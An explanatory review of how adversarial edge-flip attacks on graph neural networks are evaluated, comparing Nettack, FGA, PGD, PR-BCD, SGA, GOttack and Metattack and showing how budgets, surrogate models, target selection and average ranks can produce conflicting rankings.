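# Comparing adversarial attacks on graph neural networks fairly: how budgets, surrogate models and random seeds produce false rankings

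## What a ranking of graph attacks measures

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine learning model for graphs, which consist of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). One common use of GNNs is classifying nodes. A GNN predicts each node's class from the features of that node and its neighbours, so changing the edges can change the prediction. For example, a fraudster who controls some accounts in a social network can add or remove a few connections to change how the model classifies an account, even one he doesn't control. A structural attack is a set of edge additions and removals chosen to cause errors in a GNN's predictions.

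Researchers have proposed structural attacks since 2018 and ranked them by how many errors each one causes, but the published rankings often disagree. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, attribute much of the confusion to experimental settings that differ between papers. Understanding their argument requires knowing how the attacked model works, what problem an attack solves, and how testers turn individual errors into a ranking.

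### Node classification on a citation network

The usual example is a network of scientific papers. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used one called Cora, which has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven classes. Each paper has 1,433 features that record its words, and the direction of a citation is ignored. The model learns from 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and must predict the classes of the others. Kipf and Welling chose hyperparameters (settings such as the number of hidden units) on a validation set of 500 more labelled papers and measured accuracy on a test set of 1,000. This division of the nodes is the data split, and choosing hyperparameters by validation accuracy is model selection. The words and links of the test papers are available during training, but their labels are not.

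Kipf and Welling's model is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which most attack papers use as a victim. With two layers it reads:

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ )

- X is the feature matrix, with one row for each of the N nodes and one column for each of the C features.
- A, from which Â derives, is the N × N adjacency matrix. Its entry A(u,v) is 1 if an edge joins nodes u and v, and 0 otherwise.
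- Â is a rescaled version of A. Adding the identity matrix I gives Ã = A + I, which makes every node a neighbour of itself. Then Â(u,v) = Ã(u,v) / √(d(u) · d(v)), where d(u) is the sum of row u of Ã, or the number of u's neighbours plus one.
- W₀ (C × H) and W₁ (H × F) are the weights that training adjusts, for H hidden units and F classes.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and softmax turns each row into probabilities that add up to one.
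- Z is the N × F output. Row v holds the probability of each class for node v, and the largest entry is the prediction.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss L, the sum of −ln Z(v, y) over the labelled nodes v, where y is the true class of v. The random seed, a number that fixes the initial weights and other random choices in a run, affects which weights training produces.

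If a paper has three neighbours, its d is 4. Its own words then have weight 1/4 in the first layer, and the words of a neighbour with no other links (d = 2) have weight 1/√8, about 0.35. Adding one citation raises the paper's d to 5. This brings in the new neighbour's words and reduces the old weights to 1/5 and about 0.32. The same change would hardly matter for a paper with a hundred neighbours. Because the formula multiplies by Â twice, information travels two steps, so an attacker can also affect a paper by changing its neighbours' links.

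### The attack as an optimisation problem

Call the GNN under attack the victim model, and call one change to the graph, which adds a missing edge or removes an existing one, an edge flip. The attacker may make at most Δ flips; this limit is the perturbation budget. Writing T for the set of nodes under attack and A′ for the altered adjacency matrix, the problem is:

maximise over A′: the number of nodes v in T that the victim misclassifies on (A′, X)

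subject to: Σ |A′(u,v) − A(u,v)| ≤ Δ, summed over pairs with u < v

The condition u < v makes each pair count once. An undirected edge occupies two entries of the matrix, so Δ flips alter 2Δ entries, as Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. A tester who mixed up the two counts would give one attack twice the budget of another.

Many authors add further conditions so that the changes stay hard to notice. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) accept an altered graph only if its degree distribution (how many nodes have one link, two links and so on) is very close to the original's under a statistical test. Zügner and Günnemann also forbid flips that cut a node off entirely. An attack under such rules has fewer changes to choose from than one without them, even if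 both papers report the same Δ.

The count of errors is an awkward thing to maximise, since it stays flat until a prediction tips over. Attacks therefore tend to work on a smoother quantity such as the classification margin. For a node v with true class y, and with g(v,c) for the score that the model gives to class c, the margin is:

M(v) = g(v,y) − max g(v,c) over all classes c other than y

Suppose a GCN gives a paper on learning theory a probability of 0.6 for "theory" and 0.3 for the next best class. The margin M is 0.3. If a flip changes these scores to 0.4 and 0.5, M falls to −0.1 and the prediction is wrong. Zügner and colleagues use log probabilities and maximise the lead of the best rival class over the original one. This lead has the opposite sign to M, so it is negative while the original class is ahead and positive once a rival overtakes it. It is also on a different scale. For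 the scores 0.6 and 0.3, the lead is ln 0.3 − ln 0.6, or about −0.69, while M is 0.3. Comparing figures from two papers therefore requires a common sign and scale.

Even with a good objective, an attack has a very large number of options to search. Cora's 2,708 papers form about 3.7 million pairs, each a possible flip. There are nearly 7 trillion ways to choose two flips and more than 10³⁰ ways to choose five. At such budgets an attack has to take shortcuts, such as repeatedly applying the best single flip. The errors it causes are therefore a lower bound on the damage that Δ flips could do. A ranking of attacks compares search methods, and it can change without any change in the victim model's true vulnerability.

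### Evasion and poisoning

The problem changes greatly depending on whether the victim trains before or after the attack. In an evasion attack, the victim trains on the clean graph, its weights stay fixed, and the attacker then alters the graph it makes predictions on. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph first and the victim trains on the result. Zügner and colleagues regard poisoning as the natural case for this kind of node classification, because the test nodes already take part in training.

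Poisoning is a two-level (bilevel) problem. If θ stands for all the victim's weights, the attacker must

maximise over A′: the errors of the victim with weights θ(A′)

where θ(A′) minimises: the training loss L on (A′, X)

Each candidate graph on the upper level requires training a model on the lower level, so an exact search for the single worst flip on Cora would take about 3.7 million training runs. Zügner and colleagues avoid this by training a simplified model once on the clean graph and holding its weights fixed while they select flips. They train the victim model only after the flips are chosen. Zügner and Günnemann instead treat the graph as a hyperparameter. They differentiate through the training steps to compute how a small change in each entry of A would affect the loss after training, then make the most promising flip and repeat. Their attacker does not have the labels of the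 test nodes he wants the model to misclassify. He can maximise the loss on the training nodes and hope that errors on the test nodes also increase, or train a model to guess the missing labels and maximise the loss on those guesses.

The same altered graph can cause a different number of errors in the victim model as first trained (evasion) than in a victim retrained on the altered graph (poisoning). A score is therefore incomplete unless it is labeled "evasion" or "poisoning".

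### Targets and the attacker's knowledge

A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify one chosen node, while an untargeted attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole graph. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) calls these "local" and "global" attacks. In a targeted test, each node usually gets its own budget and its own altered copy of the clean graph, so a test on fifty nodes involves fifty separate attacks. An untargeted attack has one budget and produces one altered graph.

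Attack evaluations also start from different error rates. Testers of targeted attacks commonly pick nodes that the victim classifies correctly, so the error rate is zero before the attack. Zügner and Günnemann, whose attack is untargeted, define the misclassification rate as one minus accuracy, so a victim with 80% accuracy on the clean graph starts at 20%. In targeted poisoning tests, however, retraining can change the prediction for a node with a very small margin even if the graph is unchanged, and a careless tester would attribute that error to the attack.

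Ngo and colleagues distinguish three settings by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access to the victim's parameters and to the labels, and a black-box attacker has neither. Most comparisons in this field assume a gray-box attacker, who has the graph and the training labels but cannot see the victim model. Such an attacker carries out a transfer attack by training a surrogate model, computing the flips against it, and applying them to the victim in the hope that they work there too. The surrogate may be much simpler than the victim. Zügner and colleagues, for example, drop the ReLU from the GCN, which merges the two weight matrices into one and reduces the model to softmax(Â² X W).

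A gray-box score depends on both how well the attack searches and how closely its surrogate resembles the victim, so either could explain why one attack beats another. This problem is worse when the victim has a built-in defence. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) argues that flips transferred from an undefended surrogate test only a narrow range of possible failures. It recommends adaptive attacks, which an attacker computes against the defended victim using knowledge of its defence.

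### From errors to an average rank

The basic measurement in a targeted test is the misclassification rate, the share of attacked nodes that the victim gets wrong; a higher rate means a stronger attack. If a tester uses K data splits, R training runs on each split and T target nodes per run, then:

misclassification rate = (errors over all splits, runs and targets) / (K · R · T)

This gives one number for one setting, say a budget of two flips against a GCN on Cora under poisoning. A large study has dozens of settings, and readers want a single order. Many authors supply it with an average rank. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, give the usual formula. In each setting:

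rank of a method = 1 + (number of methods that did better) + ½ · (number of methods that tied with it)

The average rank is the mean of these ranks over all settings, and lower is better. Painsky (2026) explains in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* that average rank is appealing when typical scores differ greatly between datasets, because the largest scores would dominate a plain mean. This reason is weaker for attacks than elsewhere because every misclassification rate lies between 0 and 100%, although larger budgets and weaker victims do raise the rates.

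The price is that ranks discard the size of the gaps. The table below uses invented misclassification rates for three attacks in five settings.

| Setting | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 41% | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 36% | 35% | 22% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 22% | 45% | 28% |
| Mean rate | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Average rank, A and B only | 1.4 | 1.6 | |
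| Average rank, all three | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

With only A and B in the study, A ranks first. It wins three settings by one point each and loses the other two by 30 and 23 points, but the average rank ignores the size of these margins. Adding C, which has the lowest mean rate of the three, moves B ahead of A, although no score of A or B has changed. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues warn that authors can exploit this, deliberately or not, through their choice of competitors. Significance tests built on average ranks have the same defect, as Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) argue in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* They recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes some account of the size of the differences.

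Results in different settings can also depend on one another. Painsky assumes that the rankings on different datasets are independent, as do most methods of this kind. Three graphs, four victim models and five budgets make sixty settings, but an attack that happens to suit one graph ranks well in all twenty settings that use it.

### Choices to fix before a comparison

Before two attacks can compete on equal terms, a tester has to settle at least the following:

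- The graph, down to the exact version. Kipf and Welling's Cora has 5,429 edges, while Ngo and colleagues list 5,069 for the same number of papers. The Cora-ML graph that Zügner and colleagues use is a different one, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges.
- The data split. Twenty labels per class gives a victim on Cora 140 training nodes; a 10% share gives it about 270.
- The victim model and its tuning, including whether model selection takes place afresh on each split and whether the victim has a defence.
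- The surrogate model, with its own tuning, for any attack that needs one.
- The budget, what counts against it, and any extra conditions on the altered graph.
- The target nodes. Nodes with small margins or few neighbours are easier prey, so a list that favours them can raise the rate of every attack, and not necessarily by the same amount.
- The number of runs, over both splits and random seeds, along with the spread of the results. If the rate of one attack moves by five points from seed to seed, a two-point lead in a single run is weak evidence that it is the stronger attack.

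## How six attack papers tested their own methods

Ngo and colleagues benchmark six published attacks: Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack. The attacks differ in how many flips they consider, how they estimate each flip's effect, and how the original papers tested them.

### How Nettack picks its flips

Nettack is the 2018 attack of Zügner and colleagues, and it attacks one node at a time. It chooses flips on their linear surrogate, softmax(Â² X W). Softmax shifts the log scores of all classes by the same amount, which cancels out when one class is compared with another, so they leave it out. For a target node v with original class y, Nettack tries to raise the lead of the best rival class:

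lead(v) = max over c ≠ y of [Â² X W](v,c) − [Â² X W](v,y)

The attack runs as a loop:

1. List all flips that the rules allow.
2. Compute the lead that the surrogate would give after each of them.
3. Make the flip with the highest lead.
4. Stop if the budget is used up. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Suppose the lead is −1.2 and three possible flips would change it to −1.3, −0.9 and −0.4. Nettack makes the flip that gives −0.4 and starts the next round from there. Because it scores flips one at a time, it can miss a pair of flips that have a small effect individually but a large effect together.

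Trying every flip takes less computation than one might expect. The product XW never changes, because an edge flip affects neither the features nor the weights. Only the target's row of Â² matters, and its entries are zero for all nodes more than two steps away. Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry in constant time after a flip. In what they call a direct attack, every change must also involve the target. This leaves at most 2,809 possible flips on the 2,810 nodes of Cora-ML, instead of about 3.9 million. In an influencer attack, the attacker cannot change the target directly and works through other nodes. Zügner and colleagues use five random neighbours of the target.

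Nettack can change node features as well as edges. On a citation graph, changing features means adding or deleting words in a paper. Each changed word counts against the same budget as an edge flip, and the attack may add only words that plausibly go with those already in the paper. A Nettack score can therefore reflect changes that a purely structural attack could not make.

The rule for edges concerns the degree distribution. Zügner and colleagues assume that degrees follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α). They estimate α from the n nodes whose degree is at least some minimum m:

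α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln( dᵢ / (m − ½) )

They fit this law to the original graph, to the altered graph and to both sets of degrees pooled together. Writing ℓ for the log-likelihood of each fit (a measure of how well the law describes the data), they compute:

Λ = 2 · [ ℓ(original) + ℓ(altered) − ℓ(pooled) ]

If the two graphs have nearly the same degree distribution, two separate fits are hardly better than one common fit, and Λ is close to zero. Nettack accepts a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004. This limit is very strict, since two sets of degrees drawn independently from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. Zügner and colleagues also ran Nettack without the limit and concluded that the limit did not hinder the attack.

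### Five other ways to search

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, use one gradient calculation to choose each flip instead of trying every flip in turn. Their attack, FGA, trains an ordinary two-layer GCN and takes the cross-entropy loss of the target node alone. The derivative of this loss with respect to A(u,v) estimates how changing that entry would affect the loss. A positive value favours adding the edge, and a negative value favours removing it. FGA averages the values for (u,v) and (v,u), skips impossible changes such as removing a missing edge, and flips the pair with the largest absolute value. It then recalculates the gradient for the next flip. These estimates can be wrong because a derivative describes a tiny change, while a flip moves an entry from 0 to 1 or back. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the true changes in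 loss and found that the two often disagreed, sometimes in sign.

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes PGD, short for projected gradient descent, which chooses its flips only at the end. PGD gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, treated as the probability of flipping that pair. Each round moves all these numbers a little in the direction that does the most damage. Their total may then exceed the budget Δ, so a projection step subtracts the same amount μ from every number and cuts the results off at 0 and 1, with μ chosen so that they add up to Δ. For example, with a budget of one flip and the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, μ is 0.35 and the new values are 0.55, 0.45 and 0. After the last round, PGD draws many random sets of flips from these probabilities, discards those over budget, and keeps the most damaging of the rest.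 In the example, about a quarter of the draws would contain both remaining flips and exceed the budget. The paper also offers a version for victim models that retrain, which alternates between updating the flips and updating the model's weights.

PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the graph's size. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) estimate that a dense attack of this kind needs around 20 GB of memory on PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes. Their own attack, PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), works on a random block of pairs at a time. After each update and projection, it replaces the pairs whose probability has dropped to zero with newly drawn ones. If more than half of the block is still above zero, it replaces the lowest half instead. Later it stops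 drawing new pairs and fine-tunes the ones it has. According to *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), the attack ends by drawing several sets of flips and returning the best one. Its memory use depends on the size of the block, so Geisler and colleagues could attack accuracy over a whole graph of 2.5 million nodes, with some 3 trillion pairs.

Geisler and colleagues also changed the loss that the attack maximises. They found that an untargeted attack on cross-entropy uses much of its budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies, because making a wrong prediction worse still raises the loss. They instead use the hyperbolic tangent of the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong class beats the correct class. This function is steepest near zero, where a small change can flip the prediction, and flattens out on both sides. They report that better losses can double the strength of an attack.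 With the same loss, PR-BCD and PGD performed about equally well on small graphs over a wide range of block sizes. If a tester runs PGD with cross-entropy and PR-BCD with the new loss, PR-BCD may therefore win because of its loss rather than its search method.

SGA, which Li and colleagues published in 2020, reduces computation in a different way. Ngo and colleagues describe it as a gradient attack that searches only a small subgraph around the target. Its surrogate is SGC, a simplified GCN without the ReLU. Geisler and colleagues point out that a two-layer SGC is identical to Nettack's surrogate. SGA and Nettack can thus use the same surrogate and still choose different flips, because SGA follows gradients within a subgraph while Nettack tries each allowed flip.

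GOttack (2025) uses graph orbits to shorten the list of possible flips. An orbit is a set of positions in a small pattern that are interchangeable by symmetry. For example, in a path of three nodes, the two ends belong to one orbit and the middle node to another. According to Ngo and colleagues, GOttack uses these positions to select promising edges and scores only those on its surrogate, whereas Nettack scores every candidate edge. The shorter lists save a lot of time. In their tests, attacking 50 nodes on PubMed with five flips each took Nettack about 1,754 seconds, GOttack 554 and SGA 20.

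If GOttack and Nettack use the same surrogate under the same rules, Nettack considers every flip that passes GOttack's filter, so GOttack's first flip can never score higher than Nettack's on that surrogate. GOttack can still cause more errors in the victim model, because a flip that scores lower on the surrogate may do more damage there. With a budget of one flip, a win for GOttack would therefore have to come from the mismatch between surrogate and victim, or from chance.

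### Nettack's own experiments

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on two citation graphs, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. They used labels for 20% of the nodes, half for training and half for validation, and averaged the results over five random splits and initialisations. The budget was the target's degree (its number of links) plus two, because nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack. This allowed up to five changes for a paper with three links and up to 102 for a blog with 100.

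For each split they picked 40 target nodes among the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the highest margin, the 10 with the lowest margin and 20 random ones. The rule ensures that both easy and hard targets are present, but it also fixes their proportions. The resulting misclassification rate is:

rate = ¼ · (rate on high-margin nodes) + ¼ · (rate on low-margin nodes) + ½ · (rate on random nodes)

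If an attack succeeds on all the low-margin nodes, none of the high-margin nodes and 40% of the random ones, it scores 45%, although 40% is the better estimate of its success rate on correctly classified test nodes in general. The rule also doesn't account for degree, so most of the random nodes on a sparse citation graph will have few links.

Zügner and colleagues attacked three models: a GCN; a Column Network (CLN), which is another kind of GNN; and DeepWalk, which ignores node features and learns a vector for each node from random walks over the graph. They compared evasion and poisoning on the GCN, averaging the poisoning results over ten retrained models. Direct attacks succeeded on almost every target, even under poisoning. The paper's remaining results are all for poisoning.

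There were no earlier attacks of this kind to compare with, so they used two baselines. One was FGSM, a gradient method from image classification that they adapted to edges. The other connected the target to random nodes of a different class. Their results, converted here from accuracy to misclassification rates, were:

| Graph and victim | Before the attack | Nettack, direct | FGSM | Random edges | Nettack, influencer |
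|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 10% | 99% | 97% | 39% | 33% |
| Cora-ML, CLN | 16% | 83% | 82% | 48% | 32% |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 18% | 98% | 90% | 54% | 41% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 12% | 98% | 93% | 40% | 38% |
| Citeseer, CLN | 24% | 80% | 77% | 48% | 46% |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 29% | 99% | 95% | 62% | 52% |
| PolBlogs, GCN | 7% | 94% | 59% | 64% | 14% |
| PolBlogs, CLN | 8% | 53% | 45% | 44% | 38% |
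| PolBlogs, DeepWalk | 37% | 94% | 63% | 70% | 9% |

Direct Nettack has the highest rate in every row, but its lead varies greatly. It beats FGSM by 35 points on PolBlogs with a GCN and by two on Cora-ML. Across five splits of 40 targets each, two points is about four of the 200 targets. The paper's table gives no standard deviations, so it is impossible to tell whether a gap this small would appear again in another five splits.

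Other rows are hard to interpret without a measure of spread. On PolBlogs, random edges beat FGSM against both the GCN and DeepWalk, and the influencer attack appears to have improved DeepWalk, reducing its errors from 37% to 9%. Perhaps DeepWalk's results on this graph vary widely between training runs, but this is a guess. The clean-graph column also shows that the victims misclassified 7% to 37% of the targets before any attack, because the surrogate, not the victim, determined which nodes qualified as targets.

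Zügner and colleagues also reported results by node degree. Nettack caused errors on 99.7% of targets with one to five edges and on 95% of those with a hundred or more. The difference is small largely because the budget lets the attacker add more edges to a node than it originally had.

### An audit of the six papers

In an appendix, Ngo and colleagues list what they consider flaws in how each attack was first evaluated. The table below combines their list with details from the original papers on Nettack, FGA, PGD and PR-BCD. An asterisk marks an entry based only on Ngo and colleagues, and a dash means they record nothing on that point.

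| Attack | Victims | Splits and runs | Reported spread | Target nodes | Tuning of victims | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack (2018) | GCN, CLN, DeepWalk | 5 random splits | None in the main results | 10 high-margin, 10 low-margin, 20 random | No account given | Public; splits not public* |
| FGA (2018) | GCN and 5 node-embedding methods | Number not stated | None in the results | 20 random per class; also 40 hubs and 40 bridge nodes | Same embedding settings on every graph; GCN unclear* | Not public* |
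| PGD (2019) | GCN* | 5 random splits* | Standard deviation* | None singled out (untargeted) | Unclear* | Public; splits not public* |
| PR-BCD (2021) | GCN and 8 other models, several with defences* | 3 random splits*; 5 seeds in a test of block size | Three-sigma error in the test of block size | Whole graph; for single nodes, a rule similar to Nettack's* | Fixed settings for all splits* | Public* |
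| SGA (2020) | GCN and 4 other GNNs* | Unclear* | – | Random* | Unclear* | – |
| GOttack (2025) | 3 undefended and 4 defended GNNs* | No variation of splits* | – | Nettack's rule* | Fixed settings* | – |

No two papers have the same entries in the table. According to this audit, none of the six clearly retuned its victim models on each split, and skipping this step can considerably change an attack's measured strength. Four of the benchmark's five authors also wrote GOttack, so the unflattering entries in GOttack's row come from people with first-hand knowledge of its experiments.

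Ngo and colleagues' appendix does not fully match the original papers. In the text, they say that Nettack was tested against only one victim model, a GCN, though their table correctly lists three. They also describe FGA's targets as random nodes chosen by label and leave out two other tests. In these, Chen and colleagues attacked the 40 nodes with the most links in each graph (hubs) and the 40 that lie on the most shortest paths between other nodes (bridge nodes). Hubs were harder to attack than random targets. Against a GCN on PolBlogs, with FGA limited to the target's own links, the success rate fell from 85.74% on random targets to 45% on hubs.

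At least two of the early papers did examine high-degree nodes, which qualifies the benchmark's complaint that earlier tests neglected them, although the headline figures for both attacks came from other targets. Going by the papers' own descriptions, only two of the five later ones in the table, those on PR-BCD and GOttack, follow Nettack's rule for choosing targets, though Ngo and colleagues write that most prior work does.

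### How two papers can both report a win

Nettack and the gradient attacks are the clearest case. Zügner and colleagues found that Nettack beat a gradient attack on a citation graph, and explained the result by the poor fit between gradients and discrete changes. In the same year, Chen and colleagues found that a gradient attack beat Nettack on a graph of nearly the same name. The two tests against a GCN compare as follows:

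| | Zügner and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Cora-ML: 2,810 nodes, 7,981 edges | Cora: 2,708 nodes, 5,429 edges |
| Budget per target | Degree plus two | Up to 20 |
| Targets | 40 per split, half of them chosen by margin | 20 random nodes from each of 7 classes |
| Changes open to Nettack | Edges and words | Edges |
| Gradient attack | FGSM | FGA, limited to links of the target |
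| Result | Nettack 99%, FGSM 97% | FGA 100%, Nettack 92.87% |

Both results can be correct, because the two tests used different gradient attacks and Nettack had fewer options in the second. The budgets also differed, and neither was always larger. Zügner and colleagues' rule allows 6 changes for a node with four links and 102 for a node with a hundred, while Chen and colleagues' rule allows 20 for either node.

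The published numbers don't show which difference reversed the order. One plausible cause is that Nettack, unlike FGA, must keep the degree distribution almost unchanged, and adding twenty links at one node of a sparse graph may make that much harder than adding six. Another is that FGA computes its gradients on a GCN with the same layers as the GCN it later attacks, whereas Nettack uses its linear surrogate.

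The effect of the budget is clearest for nodes with many links. Chen and colleagues report that Nettack succeeded on only 10% of the hubs of PolBlogs when the victim was a GCN, while Zügner and colleagues report 95% for nodes with a hundred links or more. The difference in budget could account for this gap. For a node with 100 links, Chen and colleagues allowed 20 changes, while Zügner and colleagues allowed 102, which is more than the number of existing links.

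Even within one experiment, the winner can depend on the metric. Chen and colleagues also measured the average number of link changes an attack needed to succeed, counting each failure as 20. On Citeseer with node2vec, another embedding method, FGA succeeded on 100% of targets and Nettack on 93.93%. But Nettack needed slightly fewer changes on average (6.34 against 6.50), so it would be the better choice for someone who values stealth over success rate.

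The mix of targets alone can reverse an order too. Take two invented attacks whose success rates on each kind of node never change:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on nodes with few links | 95% | 80% |
| Success on hubs | 10% | 40% |
| Score if 10% of targets are hubs | 86.5% | 76% |
| Score if 50% of targets are hubs | 52.5% | 60% |

A would lead by 10.5 points if targets were drawn at random from a sparse graph, but B would lead by 7.5 if hubs and ordinary nodes were chosen in equal numbers. Each method's inventor could therefore report a lead with correct arithmetic and a defensible choice of targets. Publishing the rates for each kind of node would resolve the dispute by showing that A is better on ordinary nodes and B on hubs.

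Some of the claimed wins come from different tasks. Xu and colleagues report that PGD outperforms earlier attacks at an equal budget, but they focus on untargeted attacks. Geisler and colleagues study evasion by an attacker who has full access to the victim model. According to Ngo and colleagues, Geisler's group did not compare PR-BCD with Nettack or FGA, even on small graphs. To rank PGD and PR-BCD alongside Nettack, a tester has to run them against single nodes and through a surrogate. The resulting ranks describe the attacks under different conditions from those of their first reported successes.

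## How the choice of surrogate model decides which attack looks strongest

In a gray-box test, changing the surrogate alone can move an attack from first place to fourth.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a formula for the damage that carries over from a surrogate to a victim. They consider classifiers with numerical inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the same gradient for the surrogate. An attacker who may move the input by a distance ε moves it in the direction of ĝ, because he cannot see g. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the victim's loss rises by:

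increase ≈ ε · |g| · R, with R = (ĝ · g) / (|ĝ| · |g|)

Here |g| is the length of the victim's gradient, which measures how sensitive the victim is to any attack. R, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With ε = 0.1, |g| = 2 and R = 0.6, the attack raises the loss by 0.12, while an attacker with access to the victim would raise it by 0.2.

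Demontis and colleagues add a measure of how much the surrogate's loss ℓ̂ at a given input depends on the data that happened to train it:

V = mean of ℓ̂² − (mean of ℓ̂)²

The means average over surrogates trained on different samples of the same kind of data. If V is large, an attack may exploit a quirk of one trained surrogate that the victim lacks. V tends to grow with a model's complexity, or its capacity to fit the training data. Complexity is comparable only within one type of model, for example between two neural networks, one trained with a penalty on large weights and one without.

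For evasion, Demontis and colleagues trained victims and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten digits, and also attacked detectors of malicious Android apps. Attacks computed on surrogates of low complexity transferred better on average. On the digits, surrogates with only a fifth of the training data did about as well as those with all of it. For poisoning, they added false examples to a training set of digits or faces. The best surrogates there mostly had the same complexity as the victim, although the difference was not significant on the faces. Some poisoning attacks did more damage when computed on a surrogate than on the victim. They explain that a smoother model can guide the search to a better solution.

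Applying these results to graphs takes care. A pixel attack can follow the whole gradient, but an edge attack such as FGA flips only the pairs with the largest usable values. R describes agreement over the whole list of pairs, while the attack depends on the top of the list. Suppose the victim's gradient for three possible flips is (4, 3, 0), and take two surrogates:

| | Gradient | R | Victim's loss after one flip | After two flips |
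|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate 1 | (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 | +3 | +7 |
| Surrogate 2 | (4, 0, 3) | 0.64 | +4 | +4 |

In this linear example, the surrogate with lower alignment gives the stronger attack with a budget of one flip but the weaker attack with two. Good alignment makes an attack more likely to transfer, but it doesn't guarantee which surrogate will give the stronger attack at a given budget.

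### How Metattack differentiates through training

Metattack is the name of Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 poisoning attack, which differentiates through the training of a surrogate. For an attack loss L that the attacker wants to raise, the gradient for one entry a of the adjacency matrix has two parts:

dL/da = ∂L/∂a + Σ ∂L/∂θₖ · dθₖ/da, summed over all weights θₖ

The first part is the edge's effect on a model with fixed weights, and the sum is its effect through training. If the first part is +0.2 for a missing edge and the sum is −0.6, the total is −0.4. Adding the edge would then hurt a victim that had already been trained but help one trained on the altered graph.

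The difficult factor is dθₖ/da. Training changes a weight in many small steps, and each step depends on the graph. For a single weight θ and a learning rate α, one step is:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α · ∂L_train/∂θ

Differentiating both sides with respect to a gives a rule for carrying the derivative from one step to the next:

dθ(t+1)/da = dθ(t)/da − α · [ ∂²L_train/∂θ∂a + ∂²L_train/∂θ² · dθ(t)/da ]

The derivative starts at zero because the initial weights do not depend on the graph. Metattack tracks it through training, then scores each pair of nodes by (1 − 2a) · dL/da, where 1 − 2a is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one. The attack makes the flip with the highest score, retrains the surrogate and repeats. Its Meta-Train version uses the loss on labelled nodes, and Meta-Self uses the loss on guessed labels.

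Every quantity in these formulas comes from the surrogate, including its layers, initial weights and training schedule. If the victim differs in any of these, the predicted effect of a flip may be wrong.

### SRLIM: a surrogate that preserves the layout of the graph

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks*, changed how the surrogate trains. A GCN that learns only to predict classes draws the nodes of each class together in its hidden layer and loses much of the information about how close they were in the graph. Liu and colleagues argue that gradients from such a model suit that model too closely. Their method, SRLIM, adds a second term to the training loss:

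loss = cross-entropy + λ · mismatch

To compute the mismatch, SRLIM measures the distance between two nodes along the shortest path that joins them, and gives pairs with no path a very large distance. It converts each distance to a similarity. If a is the similarity of a pair in the input graph and b its similarity in the hidden layer, the pair contributes:

a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

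This is zero if a and b are equal. A pair with a = 0.8 and b = 0.3 contributes about 0.53, so training pushes b back towards 0.8. The constant λ sets the weight of this goal relative to correct classification.

SRLIM borrows its search from EpoAtk, an earlier gradient attack that sometimes passes over the top-ranked flip and chooses among several candidates by their effect on the loss. Comparing SRLIM with EpoAtk therefore comes close to changing the surrogate alone. Liu and colleagues ran untargeted poisoning attacks on Citeseer, Cora and Cora-ML, with labels for 10% of the nodes and budgets of 1%, 3% and 5% of the edges. They repeated each test 20 times, dropped the highest and lowest results and averaged the rest. The surrogate was always a GCN. The victim was either a GCN with the same layers or ChebNet, an older graph network with a different kind of filter. At a budget of 5%, the misclassification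 rates were:

| | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, ChebNet | Cora, GCN | Cora, ChebNet | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, ChebNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 32.2% | 31.5% | 18.9% | 20.6% | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Meta-Self | 38.5% | 33.0% | 26.8% | 24.3% | 21.9% | 21.2% |
| EpoAtk | 39.4% | 33.3% | 29.6% | 24.0% | 28.4% | 19.5% |
| SRLIM | 40.1% | 33.9% | 30.8% | 25.1% | 29.4% | 19.6% |

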